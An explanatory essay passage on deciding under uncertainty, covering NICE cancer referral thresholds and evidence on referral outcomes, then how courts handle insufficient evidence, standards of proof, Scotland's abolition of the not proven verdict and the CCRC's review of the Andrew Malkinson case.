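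The NICE guideline also leaves room for judgment. It distinguishes patients a GP should refer from those a GP should "consider" referring, and none of it is compulsory. For children, a parent's persistent worry is reason enough to consider a referral, even if the symptoms are most likely harmless. Unlike the GP, who may have seen the child for ten minutes, a parent knows what the child is usually like.

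The GP should send the referral within one working day of deciding to refer, with a letter that makes its urgency clear. The GP should explain that the appointment is at a cancer service and, where appropriate, that most people who go there do not have cancer. Not mentioning cancer may spare the patient some worry, but a patient who thinks the appointment is routine has less reason to keep it.

Referrals can still get lost. NICE's list of what to tell patients includes how long they will wait and whom to contact if no confirmation arrives, so they can report a problem. Clinics and practices should also have a way of finding people who miss their appointments. As a further check, a practice could keep a list of its urgent referrals and look each week for any without an appointment.

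Patients who don't meet the criteria for referral need instructions too. NICE advises GPs to tell them that their risk is low, which symptoms to look out for and when to come back, perhaps in writing. The GP can book a review for an agreed time or leave the patient to come back if the symptoms persist, get worse or continue to cause worry. Booked reviews use up appointments on people who have recovered. If the decision is left to patients, they have to notice a change and be willing to bother the doctor again, and those who dismiss their symptoms are the most likely to stay away.

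Denise already has her four-to-six-week limit. She also needs to know which changes should bring her back sooner, such as coughing up blood. She needs these instructions even with a clear X-ray, because chest X-rays and stool tests can both miss cancer, as NICE warns GPs.

### What the referrals find

About 6% of urgent referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis, according to Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway* (2025). This share, called the conversion rate, is higher than the 3% threshold because the threshold is the lowest risk that justifies a referral, and many patients are well above it.

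The conversion rate needs to be read alongside the detection rate, which is the share of all new cancer patients who were diagnosed through an urgent referral. A GP who referred only patients with unmistakable tumours would have a very high conversion rate but a very low detection rate. *Trends and variation in urgent referrals for suspected cancer 2009/2010–2019/2020* (Smith, Sansom and colleagues, 2021) gives both rates for England, and the table shows some of its figures for 2019/20.

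| Suspected cancer | Conversion rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 15.3% | 32.0% |
| Urological (such as prostate and kidney) | 15.7% | 65.0% |
| Skin | 6.5% | 64.6% |
| Breast | 4.3% | 54.6% |
| Lower bowel | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| Head and neck | 2.8% | 56.0% |
| Brain and nervous system | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| All cancers | 6.6% | 53.5% |

A relatively high share of lung referrals find cancer because many of the patients have already had a suspicious X-ray. But two-thirds of lung cancers are diagnosed some other way, often late and in an emergency. Referral barely works for brain tumours, because early symptoms are seldom distinctive and GPs have no test of their own. Fewer than one referral in a hundred finds a tumour, and almost all tumours are found by other routes.

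Over the previous decade, GPs had become much more willing to refer. Round, Ashworth and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer detection via primary care urgent referral and association with practice characteristics*, counted 903,011 urgent referrals in 2009/10 and 2,245,524 in 2018/19. Although the conversion rate fell from 10.8% to 7.3%, the extra 1.34 million referrals a year came with 66,172 more cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 20 referrals. By that count, even the added referrals had a conversion rate above the 3% threshold.

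This somewhat overstates the policy's effect. The number of cancers recorded by any route rose by a third over the same period, so some of the extra cancers among the referrals would have appeared there anyway. Doctors would have found others by a slower route, so the policy gave those patients an earlier diagnosis, which may or may not have helped them.

### The cost of not referring

The best-known evidence that under-referral leads to deaths comes from Møller, Gildea and colleagues (2015), in *Use of the English urgent referral pathway for suspected cancer and mortality*. They followed 215,284 people with cancer from 8,049 general practices, all diagnosed or first treated in 2009, for up to four years. For each practice, they calculated the detection rate and how the number of urgent referrals compared with the number expected from its patients' age and sex. They compared death rates,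 allowing for each patient's age, sex and type of cancer.

Patients at the practices that used urgent referral least, who made up 37% of all patients, died at a rate 7% higher than patients at practices in the middle group. Patients at the practices that used it most died at a rate 4% lower than the middle group. After four years, an estimated 52% of patients in the low-use group had died, compared with 49% in the middle group. If urgent referral explains that whole gap, about 2,400 more patients would have been alive at four years had the low-use practices used urgent referral as much as the middle group did.

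That "if" is uncertain, because nobody assigned practices at random to refer more or less, and a practice that refers readily may be better in other ways. Its GPs may have quicker access to tests, or its local hospital may treat cancer better. Adjusting for patients' deprivation made no real difference, which rules out deprivation as the explanation but not these others. The detection rate also depends on when patients seek help. A practice whose patients put off seeing a doctor until they collapse will have a low detection rate and many deaths, however willing its GPs are to refer.

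Earlier diagnosis can also make survival look longer without postponing anybody's death. Suppose a man is diagnosed with cancer in August 2009 and dies of it in June 2013. He counts as a death within four years. If a prompt referral had brought his diagnosis forward to May 2009, he would count as a four-year survivor, even if he died on the same day. Møller and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as lead time, but had too few records of how advanced the cancers were to deal with it directly. They point to a later study that linked higher use of urgent referral to fewer advanced cancers. That is harder to explain by lead time alone, so a real benefit seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

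The conversion rate, the share of a practice's referrals that turn out to be cancer, had no connection with patients' mortality. This is a good reason not to judge GPs by how many of their referrals turn out not to be cancer.

*Concordance with urgent referral guidelines in patients presenting with any of six 'alarm' features of possible cancer* (Wiering et al., 2022) examined the records of individual patients in England with symptoms such as a breast lump, blood in the urine or difficulty swallowing. About six in ten did not get an urgent referral within two weeks. Of those, just under 4% were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Their risk was therefore slightly above the official threshold for urgent referral, although their GPs had presumably judged them to be at lower risk than the patients they referred. There may have been good reasons for not referring some of them that the records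 don't show, such as the patient declining or the GP having already booked a scan.

Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay*, pooled studies of several common cancers and found that each four-week delay to surgery was associated with a 6–8% higher risk of death. They studied waits for treatment, and a month lost before referral may do more or less harm than a month lost after diagnosis. Moore and colleagues cite a model of delays during the Covid-19 pandemic, which estimated that a two-month wait cut one-year survival by 1.4–5.0% for breast cancer and 9.1–11.6% for bladder cancer, depending on age. They reason that if speeding up a diagnosis helps as much as delaying it hurts, diagnosing a patient even one week sooner might improve survival by as much as 1%. Nobody has tested this directly, and doing so would be difficult because no ethics committee would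 let researchers delay cancer referrals at random.

### The cost of referring

At a conversion rate of 6.6%, about 2.2 million of the people GPs referred in 2019/20 did not have cancer. Each of them spent days or weeks wondering whether they had it. They also took up appointments, and crowded clinics most harm the people who do have cancer.

The National Health Service (NHS) aims to diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days for 75% of urgently referred patients. In April to June 2024, it did so for 73.6%. Cancer Research UK's breakdown shows that 75.1% of patients without cancer heard in time, but only 52.3% of those with cancer did, down from 57.3% in late 2021. The delay was worst for urological cancers, where 29% of patients heard within 28 days and more than half waited over six weeks.

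Part of the gap is unavoidable, because one test may be enough to rule cancer out, but confirming it can take several. That doesn't explain why the gap has widened. The target may have contributed, because so few of the patients it covers have cancer. If 80% of the patients without cancer get an answer within 28 days, the NHS meets its 75% target even if nobody with cancer does. A hospital under pressure to meet the target would therefore do best to speed up the easy cases.

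Figures for May to July 2025 were hardly better, with 53.3% of cancer patients hearing in time (Gunn and Lowes, 2025, *Just half of urgently referred cancer patients are being diagnosed on time*). The NHS planned to raise the overall target to 80% by March 2026, but a higher target for everyone would have the same flaw. The separate figures for people with cancer, which the NHS had just begun to publish, seem more useful.

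GPs also use the same 3% threshold however long the queue is. Only 43.5% of people with lower bowel cancer, and 53.8% of those cleared of it, were told within 28 days, which Gunn and Lowes link to pressure on the services that do camera examinations. When a clinic is full, each new referral makes other patients wait longer, so a threshold that made sense when it had spare capacity may be too low.

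The investigation can also do harm, even to someone who has the disease. Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that they would never have shortened the man's life, and investigating one can lead to a biopsy and then to treatment he didn't need. Weighing 32 unneeded referrals against one missed cancer assumes that finding a cancer is always a benefit, which may not be true here. NICE therefore tells GPs to consider referring men whose symptoms and blood test suggest prostate cancer, rather than to refer them automatically, and to take account of their preferences and other health problems. The cut-off for the blood test also rises with age, from 2.5 micrograms per litre for men in their forties to 6.5 for those in their seventies. A low cut-off for everybody would find more cancers, but it would also lead to more needless biopsies and overtreatment in some age groups.

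Anxiety is harder to measure. A patient who hears "cancer clinic" learns at once that something may be badly wrong, but may wait a month to learn that it isn't. It is easy to tell her at the start that about 94 in 100 people get good news.

### Testing before referring

A cheap test can save many patients a visit to a specialist clinic. The faecal immunochemical test, or FIT, measures traces of blood in a stool sample that the patient collects at home. Since 2023, NICE has told GPs to offer it to most people with symptoms of bowel cancer before deciding whether to refer them. GPs urgently refer patients whose result is at least 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of faeces. If the result is lower, the GP normally continues to manage the patient's care and arranges follow-up.

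A GP who can only refer or reassure has to send a patient with a 2% risk either to hospital or home. The kit adds a third option, which is cheap enough to be worth using at risks well below 3%. Moore and colleagues assumed in their calculations that about 16 in 100 lower-risk patients would test positive. The other 84 would avoid the hospital, and the 16 would be referred on stronger evidence.

NICE's *Simple home test prevents thousands of unnecessary bowel cancer referrals* reports that, nationally, GPs made 140,000 fewer urgent bowel referrals in 2024/25 than expected from the pre-pandemic trend, a shortfall of 22%, while the number of bowel cancers found held steady. Referrals for other cancers stayed roughly on trend, so a general reluctance to refer probably doesn't explain the drop. The share of bowel patients who got an answer within 28 days also rose, from 50% in July 2022 to 64%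 in August 2025, compared with a rise of four percentage points for all other cancers.

NICE was reporting on the success of its own advice, and its evidence has some gaps. The 140,000 figure depends on how many referrals there would have been without the test, which nobody can observe. Most of the improvement in waiting times came from patients whom doctors cleared, as expected, since they are the majority. The steady number of cancers doesn't show how many people with a low result had a tumour that was found later. Many such cases would probably have lowered the total, but a few could easily go unnoticed.

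The result is close to what the planners intended. National Health Executive's *New NICE guidance to save 100,000 colonoscopies a year* reported NICE's estimate that 25% fewer referrals would avoid about 94,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel. Avoiding one spares the patient the preparation and discomfort, and saves the fee.

The test also adds a step at which a practice can lose track of a patient. Some people never return the sample, and frailty or a learning disability makes it hard for others to take one. NICE says that practices should follow up people who haven't returned a sample, as they do people with a low result, and offer help to those who need it. A low result also shouldn't delay a referral when the GP has strong grounds for concern, such as an unexplained lump in the abdomen. Without that exception, a GP could use a low result to justify not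 referring a patient she was still worried about.

NICE's *How the faecal immunochemical test is changing bowel cancer referrals* describes GPs who at first doubted whether they should use the test in this way, and areas that waited for official guidance. They may have wanted better evidence, or someone else to share the blame if a patient with a low result turned out to have cancer, and official backing would satisfy either wish. By June 2025, almost 80% of urgent bowel referrals included a test result, up from under 60% two years earlier.

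### Do doctors know when to refer?

Everything so far assumes that the GP notices there is a decision to make, but a GP who is wrong and feels sure sees no reason to look for help.

Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, gave physicians easier and harder written cases. Most of them got the harder cases wrong, but their confidence was barely lower than on the easier ones. The more confident they were, the fewer further tests they asked for. In the terms of the first section, they were badly calibrated on the harder cases, where good calibration would have been most useful.

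The experiment was done on paper, with no patient to examine or follow over time. It also asked for a diagnosis, which is harder than deciding whether to refer. A GP who thinks a patient with stomach cancer probably has an ulcer has made the wrong diagnosis, but she will still refer him if she thinks cancer is at least 3% likely. So the experiment is a warning against waiting to feel unsure before referring, but it doesn't show that GPs refer the wrong people.

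Evidence from real practices is mixed. In Moore and colleagues' study, the number of people who qualified for urgent investigation was about 20% higher than the number of appointments hospitals provided for those cancers. This didn't surprise the researchers, since GPs have never followed such guidance exactly and NICE doesn't ask them to. But the totals don't show whether GPs left out the right people, and Wiering and colleagues' results suggest that a fair number of those left out should have been referred.

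Detection rates also differ between practices. Round and colleagues found that in 2018/19 the rate was about two percentage points lower at practices with the oldest GPs than at those with the youngest, after allowing for other differences. The gap had been six points a decade earlier, so older GPs seem to have either caught up or retired. The rate was also four points lower at practices in the most deprived areas than at those in the least deprived, a gap that had opened up only since 2016/17. This gap may have more to do with how and when patients seek help than with what GPs do.

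GPs learn slowly from experience how to judge the risk of cancer. England recorded about 313,500 new cancers in 2018/19, and the average practice had one full-time GP for every 2,300 patients. That works out at roughly a dozen new cancers a year for each full-time GP, spread over many types and including those that screening or an emergency department found first. A GP may go years between two cases of pancreatic cancer. If she wrongly sends a patient home, she may not find out for months, or may never find out if the patient has moved to another practice. She probably couldn't learn from this experience alone whether "probably nothing" means a 1% risk or a 5% one.

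A written threshold helps because it doesn't depend on the doctor feeling doubt. Denise's GP may be quite sure that the cough is a virus and that Denise, who is 72, has eaten less because she was ill. Under the April 2026 rule, the GP still has to weigh her, and should offer urgent tests or a referral if Denise has lost more than 5% of her weight and the loss remains unexplained.

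## What courts do when the evidence falls short

Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. A judge who persists after a warning from superiors faces a fine of €7,500 and a ban from public office for five to twenty years. The article is about gaps in the law, but France's highest civil court has also applied it to gaps in the evidence. A judge who accepts that someone has suffered a loss can't refuse to put a figure on it on the ground that the parties have provided too little evidence.

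Jurors in the criminal courts of the Roman Republic could vote to acquit or to condemn, or they could vote *non liquet* ("it is not clear"). If enough of them voted *non liquet*, the court heard the case again. Cicero describes jurors who voted this way because they thought the defendant was guilty but suspected that someone had bribed the court to convict him.

A judge in a private lawsuit could do something similar. In the second century AD, the writer Aulus Gellius had to judge a claim for an unpaid loan. The claimant was known for his honesty but had no documents or witnesses, and the defendant was a notorious cheat. Experienced advisers told Gellius to dismiss the claim for lack of proof, while the philosopher Favorinus told him to believe the better man. Gellius felt unable to do either, so he swore that the case was not clear to him and was excused from judging it, which left the claimant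 without a decision.

The best-known modern *non liquet* came from the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states and gives legal advice to the United Nations. In 1996 it gave an opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court thought this would generally be unlawful, but said it could not "conclude definitively" about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the outcome. Rosalyn Higgins, one of the dissenting judges, objected that the Court had in effect declared a *non liquet* on the most important issue, which she thought it had no right to do. Another judge, Vladlen Vereshchetin, replied that the Court was free to report a gap in the law because it was giving an advisory opinion and did not have to decide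 between parties.

His distinction explains why the duty to rule is so strict in ordinary courts. If a judge declines to rule on who owns a house, whoever is living there keeps it. Courts have more freedom before a trial begins. If a French investigating judge finds too little evidence to send someone to trial, the judge issues a *non-lieu*, which closes the case unless new evidence turns up.

### Turning doubt into a ruling

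Judges who cannot tell what happened can still fulfill their duty to rule, because the burden of proof determines in advance which side loses in such cases.

In 1976 a cargo ship called the *Popi M* sank in calm seas off Algeria after water came in through a hole in her side. The owners claimed on their insurance and suggested that a submarine had hit her. The insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine very improbable but the insurers' theory close to impossible, so he found that one had hit the ship. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned his decision in 1985. Lord Brandon pointed out that a judge doesn't have to choose between two unconvincing stories. The owners had to prove their case and had failed to, so they lost, even though nobody ever established why the ship sank.

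The burden of proof therefore lets judges admit ignorance about a fact while still giving the parties a result. But it can also require judges to disregard a large doubt. In *Re B* (2008), a judge could not tell whether a man had sexually abused his stepdaughter, though he thought there was a real possibility. The House of Lords held that this possibility could not justify taking two younger children into care. Lord Hoffmann said the law operates "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1", and an unproved allegation counts as 0.

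A GP refers patients at a 3% risk of cancer, but a family court must ignore an allegation of abuse that is, say, 40% likely to be true. This rule could leave a child with an abuser. The opposite rule would let the state remove children from their parents on suspicion, and parents can rarely prove that something never happened.

The burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants the court to change something, such as a prosecutor or a person claiming money, but legislatures can shift it. In British discrimination cases, once a worker has shown facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The employer knows why it chose another candidate, and the worker often cannot find out.

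### How sure is sure enough?

The standard of proof is how certain the court must be before the side with the burden of proof can win. In most civil cases in Britain and America, a fact only has to be more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

John Kaplan, an American law professor, worked out in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968) what probability this might mean. The calculation is the one for a doctor who cannot defer, with a wrongful conviction as the false alarm and a wrongful acquittal as the miss. Convicting has the lower expected loss when the probability of guilt is above:

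C(convicting an innocent person) / (C(convicting an innocent person) + C(acquitting a guilty one))

If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for convicting is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 0.91. When the defendant is 85% likely to be guilty, acquitting has an expected loss of 0.85, compared with 1.5 (0.15 × 10) for convicting. At 95%, the expected loss is 0.95 for acquitting and only 0.5 for convicting. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the civil standard. A juror who wants to be 99% sure before convicting must think a wrongful conviction is 99 times worse than a wrongful acquittal.

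The ten-to-one ratio comes from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer. The ratio sets the threshold for conviction, but the number of each kind of error also depends on the cases that prosecutors bring. Suppose a court with a threshold of 0.91 tries 100 people who are each 95% likely to be guilty and 100 who are each 85% likely. It convicts the first group, including about five innocent people, and acquits the second, including about 85 guilty ones. That is 17 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. If the second group were instead ten people who each had a 50% chance of being guilty, the same threshold would produce a ratio of one to one.

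Many lawyers dislike putting any number on reasonable doubt. Laurence Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), objected that a number would damage the trial. A juror who convicts at 95% has measured her doubt and decided to punish the defendant anyway, and a state that publishes a threshold of 0.91 announces that it will knowingly convict some innocent people. Tribe thought that trials should express respect for the accused as well as produce accurate verdicts. This is a serious argument against telling jurors a number, but courts don't reduce their error rate by keeping quiet about it.

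Another objection is that the harm done by each kind of error varies from case to case. A murderer who goes free may kill again. If that makes a wrongful acquittal half as bad as a wrongful conviction, the threshold falls to 0.67, and juries should convict on weaker evidence for the most dangerous crimes. Erik Lillquist, in *Recasting Reasonable Doubt* (2002), accepted that the standard should vary with the case. Others will think that the defendant facing the longest sentence has the strongest claim to a strict standard. The formula can't resolve this disagreement, because a long sentence also makes a wrongful conviction worse.

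The hardest case for Kaplan's approach is a thought experiment from Charles Nesson, another law professor. Guards see 25 prisoners in a yard from a distance. One slips away and hides, and the other 24 kill a guard. Prosecutors charge one of the 25 at random, with no other evidence. The probability that he is guilty is 0.96, which is above the 0.91 threshold, but hardly anyone would convict him. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) explains this reluctance by noting that the evidence would be exactly the same if he were the innocent one. A truthful eyewitness would probably have given different testimony about an innocent man. But eyewitnesses make mistakes, so preferring their testimony can mean relying on evidence that is wrong more often. The example at least suggests that a high probability of guilt is not enough to convict,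 even if it is necessary.

In a survey of American federal judges published in 1982, C. M. A. McCauliff found that they put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90% certainty on average, close to Kaplan's figure, but their answers varied widely. English judges avoid percentages and tell jurors that they must be sure. Jurors have even less chance than GPs to learn how often they are right when they feel sure, because most serve once or twice and never find out whether their verdicts were correct.

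### Asking another court

A court that is unsure about a question of law, rather than fact, can sometimes ask another court. Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a national court can pause a case and ask the EU Court of Justice what a piece of EU law means or whether it is valid. The case stays with the national court, which applies the answer itself, so this is closer to a GP phoning a specialist than to a referral.

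Lower courts can usually choose whether to ask about what EU law means. A court whose decision nobody can appeal normally has to. In *CILFIT* (1982), which began with Italian textile firms disputing inspection fees on imported wool, the Luxembourg court allowed three exceptions. The national court need not ask if:

- the answer could not affect the outcome of the case;
- the Luxembourg court has already dealt with the point;
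- the correct answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt.

Under the first exception, judges need not seek an answer that wouldn't help them decide the case. The last exception is very narrow, because the judge must be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to judges in other member states and in Luxembourg, taking into account that EU laws exist in many languages. In 2021 the Luxembourg court confirmed that judges don't have to check every language version, but they must explain why they aren't referring the question.

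Such a low tolerance for doubt makes sense for a final court, because no one can correct its mistakes on appeal and lower courts may copy them. But the parties must wait for an answer from the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which has recently taken about 17 months on average.

American federal courts have a similar procedure called certification. A federal judge who has to apply unclear state law can ask the state's highest court what it means. In *McKesson v. Doe* (2020), a police officer hurt by a thrown object at a protest in Louisiana had sued the protest's organiser. The US Supreme Court told the lower court to ask the Louisiana Supreme Court whether state law allowed such a claim before deciding whether the Constitution forbade it. The Louisiana court answered yes in March 2022, about 16 months later. If it had answered no, the case would have ended and the federal courts would not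 have had to decide a difficult constitutional question.

Referral doesn't help a judge who has too little evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union can explain what a regulation on wool means, but it won't determine whose wool was in a warehouse.

### When the highest court says nothing

The US Supreme Court receives several thousand requests a year to hear cases and accepts about 60. When it refuses, the lower court's decision stands, but the refusal isn't a ruling that the decision was right.

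Alexander Bickel, a professor at Yale, defended this sort of silence in *The Passive Virtues* (1961). He argued that a court that upholds a law gives it approval as well as leaving it in force. If judges had to either strike down or uphold every law they reviewed, they would have to overrule elected legislatures constantly or approve laws they thought unprincipled. By declining to rule, they could leave the question to politics for the time being and keep their principles intact for a better case. Bickel wanted the Court to do this by refusing requests for review and by applying rules about who may sue and when a dispute is ready for decision.

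In *Poe v. Ullman*, married couples and a doctor challenged Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives. The US Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1961, largely because the state hardly ever enforced the ban. To get a ruling, campaigners opened a birth control clinic, and two of them let themselves be arrested and convicted. The Court struck down the ban in 1965.

In *The Subtle Vices of the 'Passive Virtues'* (1964), a reply to Bickel, Gerald Gunther summed up Bickel's position as "100% insistence on principle, 20% of the time". Gunther accepted that the Court may turn down requests to hear cases as it pleases, because Congress gave it that choice. But he argued that the other rules for declining a case are law, and that judges who bend them to avoid an awkward subject are breaking it.

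*Naim v. Naim* is an example of what worried Gunther. Virginia's courts had annulled a marriage between a Chinese man and a white woman because the state banned interracial marriage. The man brought an appeal that the Supreme Court had a legal duty to hear. In 1956, while the South was resisting the Court's ruling against segregated schools, the Court found a technical reason not to hear it. The ban lasted another 11 years. Refusing the appeal may have protected the Court, but it harmed couples in Virginia, so the decision looks a lot like the defensive referrals that some doctors admit to making. Bickel's argument is more convincing when the law does little harm in the meantime.

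English courts also control access to their highest court. A defendant can't take a criminal appeal from the Court of Appeal to the UK Supreme Court unless the Court of Appeal first certifies that it raises a point of law of general public importance. The Law Commission's *Criminal appeals*, a consultation that opened in February 2025, proposed abolishing this requirement, under which judges can stop a higher court from even considering whether to review their own decision. (The Law Commission reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends changes to the government.)

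### Scotland's third verdict

Until 2026, Scottish juries could acquit with a verdict of "not guilty" or "not proven". Under either verdict, the accused went free and prosecutors could not normally try the case again. So "not proven" was a final decision with some doubt attached, unlike the Roman *non liquet*, which led to another hearing.

In *Scottish Jury Research* (2019), Ormston, Chalmers and colleagues tested how the extra verdict, "not proven", affected juries. They showed 64 mock juries, with more than 850 people in all, a film of a rape or assault trial lasting about an hour. Each jury then had up to 90 minutes to deliberate. Some juries had three verdicts available and others two, and the researchers also varied the size of the jury and the majority it needed. Jurors were less likely to favour a guilty verdict when "not proven" was available. The researchers concluded that abolishing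 it might lead to more convictions in finely balanced cases.

In their discussions, jurors also disagreed about what the verdict meant. Some used it when they believed the accused was guilty but thought the evidence insufficient, although "not guilty" covers that situation too. Others treated it as a compromise between jurors who disagreed, and some wrongly thought that it allowed a retrial. The mock jurors knew that nobody would go to prison, and they saw only two trials, so the size of the effect in real courts is uncertain. The confusion is more likely to carry over to real courts, because no statute defined the verdict and judges did not explain how it differed from "not guilty".

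In principle, a third verdict could distinguish a weak case from a nearly adequate one, much as a specialist's four-grade report does, but only if everyone who returns it means the same thing by it. Otherwise, an acquitted man might leave court under suspicion because one juror chose the third verdict in order to go home.

Supporters saw "not proven" as protection against wrongful conviction. This mattered because a Scottish jury of 15 could convict by eight votes to seven, even if the seven had serious doubts. An English jury of 12 needs at least ten votes to convict.

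Opponents were especially concerned about rape trials. SafeLives, a charity that campaigns against domestic abuse, describes the verdict in its *Victims, Witnesses and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* as disproportionately used in sexual offence cases. In 2019/20 it accounted for 44% of acquittals for rape and attempted rape, against 20% for all crimes, according to Scottish Government figures. One of the leading campaigners, known as Miss M, had accused a man of rape, and he was acquitted on a "not proven" verdict in 2015. She had to sue him to get a finding in her favour. In 2018 a civil court found on the balance of probabilities that he had raped her and awarded her £80,000. The two results are consistent, because an accusation can be more likely than not to be true and still leave reasonable doubt.

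In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025), Justice Secretary Angela Constance said Scotland was ending the not proven verdict because it was widely misunderstood, denied closure to complainers (the Scottish term for alleged victims) and left a lingering stigma on the accused. The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish it on 17 September 2025, by 71 votes to 46 with one abstention, according to STV News' *Scotland's not proven verdict abolished in all new trials*. The change took effect for new trials on 1 January 2026.

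The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* also raised the threshold for a conviction from a simple majority to at least two-thirds, or ten of the 15 jurors. If fewer than ten vote guilty, the accused is acquitted, since Scotland has no equivalent of the English hung jury, which can lead to a retrial. The two changes probably have opposite effects on the chance of conviction, because juries have fewer ways to acquit but need more votes to convict.

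Nobody knows which effect is stronger. The mock-jury research compared simple majorities with unanimous or nearly unanimous ones, not with two-thirds majorities. *From three verdicts to two* (King, 2025) reported that the legal profession regarded abolition as "untested", and the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) repeated solicitors' worries days before the change. Six months later, the WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026) said it was too early to assess the practical effect. Better evidence may come, because the Scottish Government has begun to allow more detailed research into how real juries deliberate.

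### Andrew Malkinson

Most legal systems let somebody reopen a case after appeals have run out. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, this is the job of the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC). It can investigate a conviction and refer it to an appeal court, but it can't overturn the conviction itself.

A jury convicted Andrew Malkinson in 2004 of a violent rape in Greater Manchester. No DNA linked him to the crime, and the case rested on witness identification. He received a life sentence with a minimum term of seven years. *Can Claims of Innocence be a Pathway to Parole?* (Smith, 2026) reports that he stayed in prison for a decade beyond his minimum term, denying the offence throughout, until the Parole Board released him in 2020.

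By 2007, forensic scientists had found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing. Malkinson applied to the CCRC in 2009, and it turned him down in 2012 without ordering further DNA tests. It turned him down again in 2020. His lawyers at the charity Appeal then obtained new DNA evidence themselves. The CCRC referred the case in January 2023, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction that July.

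The CCRC commissioned Chris Henley, a senior barrister, to review its conduct. He found that it could have uncovered the mistake almost ten years earlier. The CCRC published his report in 2024 and began work on his nine recommendations. A separate government inquiry under Judge Sarah Munro is examining the police and prosecutors as well as the CCRC, which promised to support it. The CCRC's chair and chief executive both resigned in 2025.

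The test that Parliament gave the CCRC may be partly to blame. The CCRC can refer a conviction only if there is a "real possibility" that the appeal court would not uphold it, normally because of evidence or arguments that nobody raised at the trial or on appeal. In a 1999 case, the judges explained that this generous-sounding threshold means more than an outside chance but possibly less than a probability. But the CCRC still has to predict what the appeal court will do, which isn't the same as asking whether the conviction is wrong.

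Suppose a conviction has a 40% chance of being wrong, but the appeal court is so reluctant to disturb verdicts that it would quash only one in ten wrong convictions on similar evidence. There is then a 4% chance that the conviction is wrong and an appeal would correct it, so the CCRC could reasonably refuse to refer the case. Zander writes in *Passing the buck* that nobody has yet found a way to cure the Court of Appeal's "undue reluctance to overturn jury decisions". If he is right, the referral test leads the CCRC to reproduce the reluctance it is supposed to correct.

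The test also affects which evidence the CCRC looks for. Penney Lewis, the law commissioner for criminal law, told the magazine The Justice Gap that there was persuasive evidence that the test could make investigations too narrow. The CCRC may not pay for DNA testing if it does not expect the result to sway the court, although nobody can know how strong the result will be until the testing is done.

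Roughly two in three CCRC referrals succeed, whereas only about one in 15 urgent cancer referrals in England finds cancer. The CCRC has referred about 900 cases since 1997 and says it has "obtained justice for more than 600 people". *Record number of applications to the Criminal Cases Review Commission* (2026) reports that it received 1,841 applications in 2025/26 and made 45 referrals. Referrals were up 45% on the year before, but there was still only about one for every 41 applications. The high success rate may mean that the CCRC chooses well, or that it refuses many people who deserved a hearing. As with GPs, one would need to know what happened to those it turned away, but this is harder to find out for prisoners because a missed tumour eventually shows itself and nothing similar reveals that a prisoner is innocent.

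The Law Commission has provisionally proposed replacing the test with one based on the CCRC's own view of the case. According to The Justice Gap, Graham Zellick, a former chair of the CCRC, thinks any test would cause difficulties and the bigger problem is an inconsistent Court of Appeal, whose judges may have limited experience of criminal law. The two arguments are compatible. If the CCRC referred cases on its own judgment, a reluctant court would still reject many of them, but it would at least have to consider them and explain its refusals.

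A looser test could also fill the court with hopeless appeals. The Justice Gap reported that Lewis doubted there would be a flood, though she expected people the CCRC had rejected to apply again. In December 2025, ministers expected the Law Commission's final report by late 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings* (2025). The existing test was still in use on 30 November 2026, when the CCRC described it in the notes to a press release.

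Inspectors who normally check the work of prosecutors examined 60 of the CCRC's cases and concluded that it had reached the right decision in all of them. This finding would be more reassuring if the sample had included more difficult cases. The Justice Gap's *Scepticism over ‘limited’ CPS inspection of CCRC* reported that the inspection left out cases needing more than 30 days' work, and that only six of the 60 involved multiple issues. The inspectors also found that the staff's determination to pursue every possible line of inquiry led to unnecessary work and long delays. Malkinson's lawyers at Appeal said they had not experienced this thoroughness. Both criticisms could be true, since an organisation can spend months on unnecessary inquiries and still fail to carry out a crucial test.

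### The cost of waiting

Delay mostly hurts whichever party the default works against. A company that owes a supplier money can keep using it until the court rules. Judges can add interest to the award, but that doesn't help a supplier who has gone bankrupt. In criminal cases delay can hurt both sides. The accused may be in custody or out of work, and the complainer can't put the events behind her while she has to remember them for the trial.

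In 2024/25, the median case in Scotland's High Court took about two years and four months from the police first learning of the offence to the verdict, and the median for sexual crimes was two years and 11 months (Scottish Government, *Journey times in the Scottish Criminal Justice System, 2024-25*). *Juryless trials won't fix a broken court system* (Collins, 2026) describes complainants in England and Wales who prepare to face an alleged abuser in court, then learn at the last minute that they must wait another year. Some give up, and the delay then in practice has the same effect as a decision for the accused, though no one has weighed the evidence.

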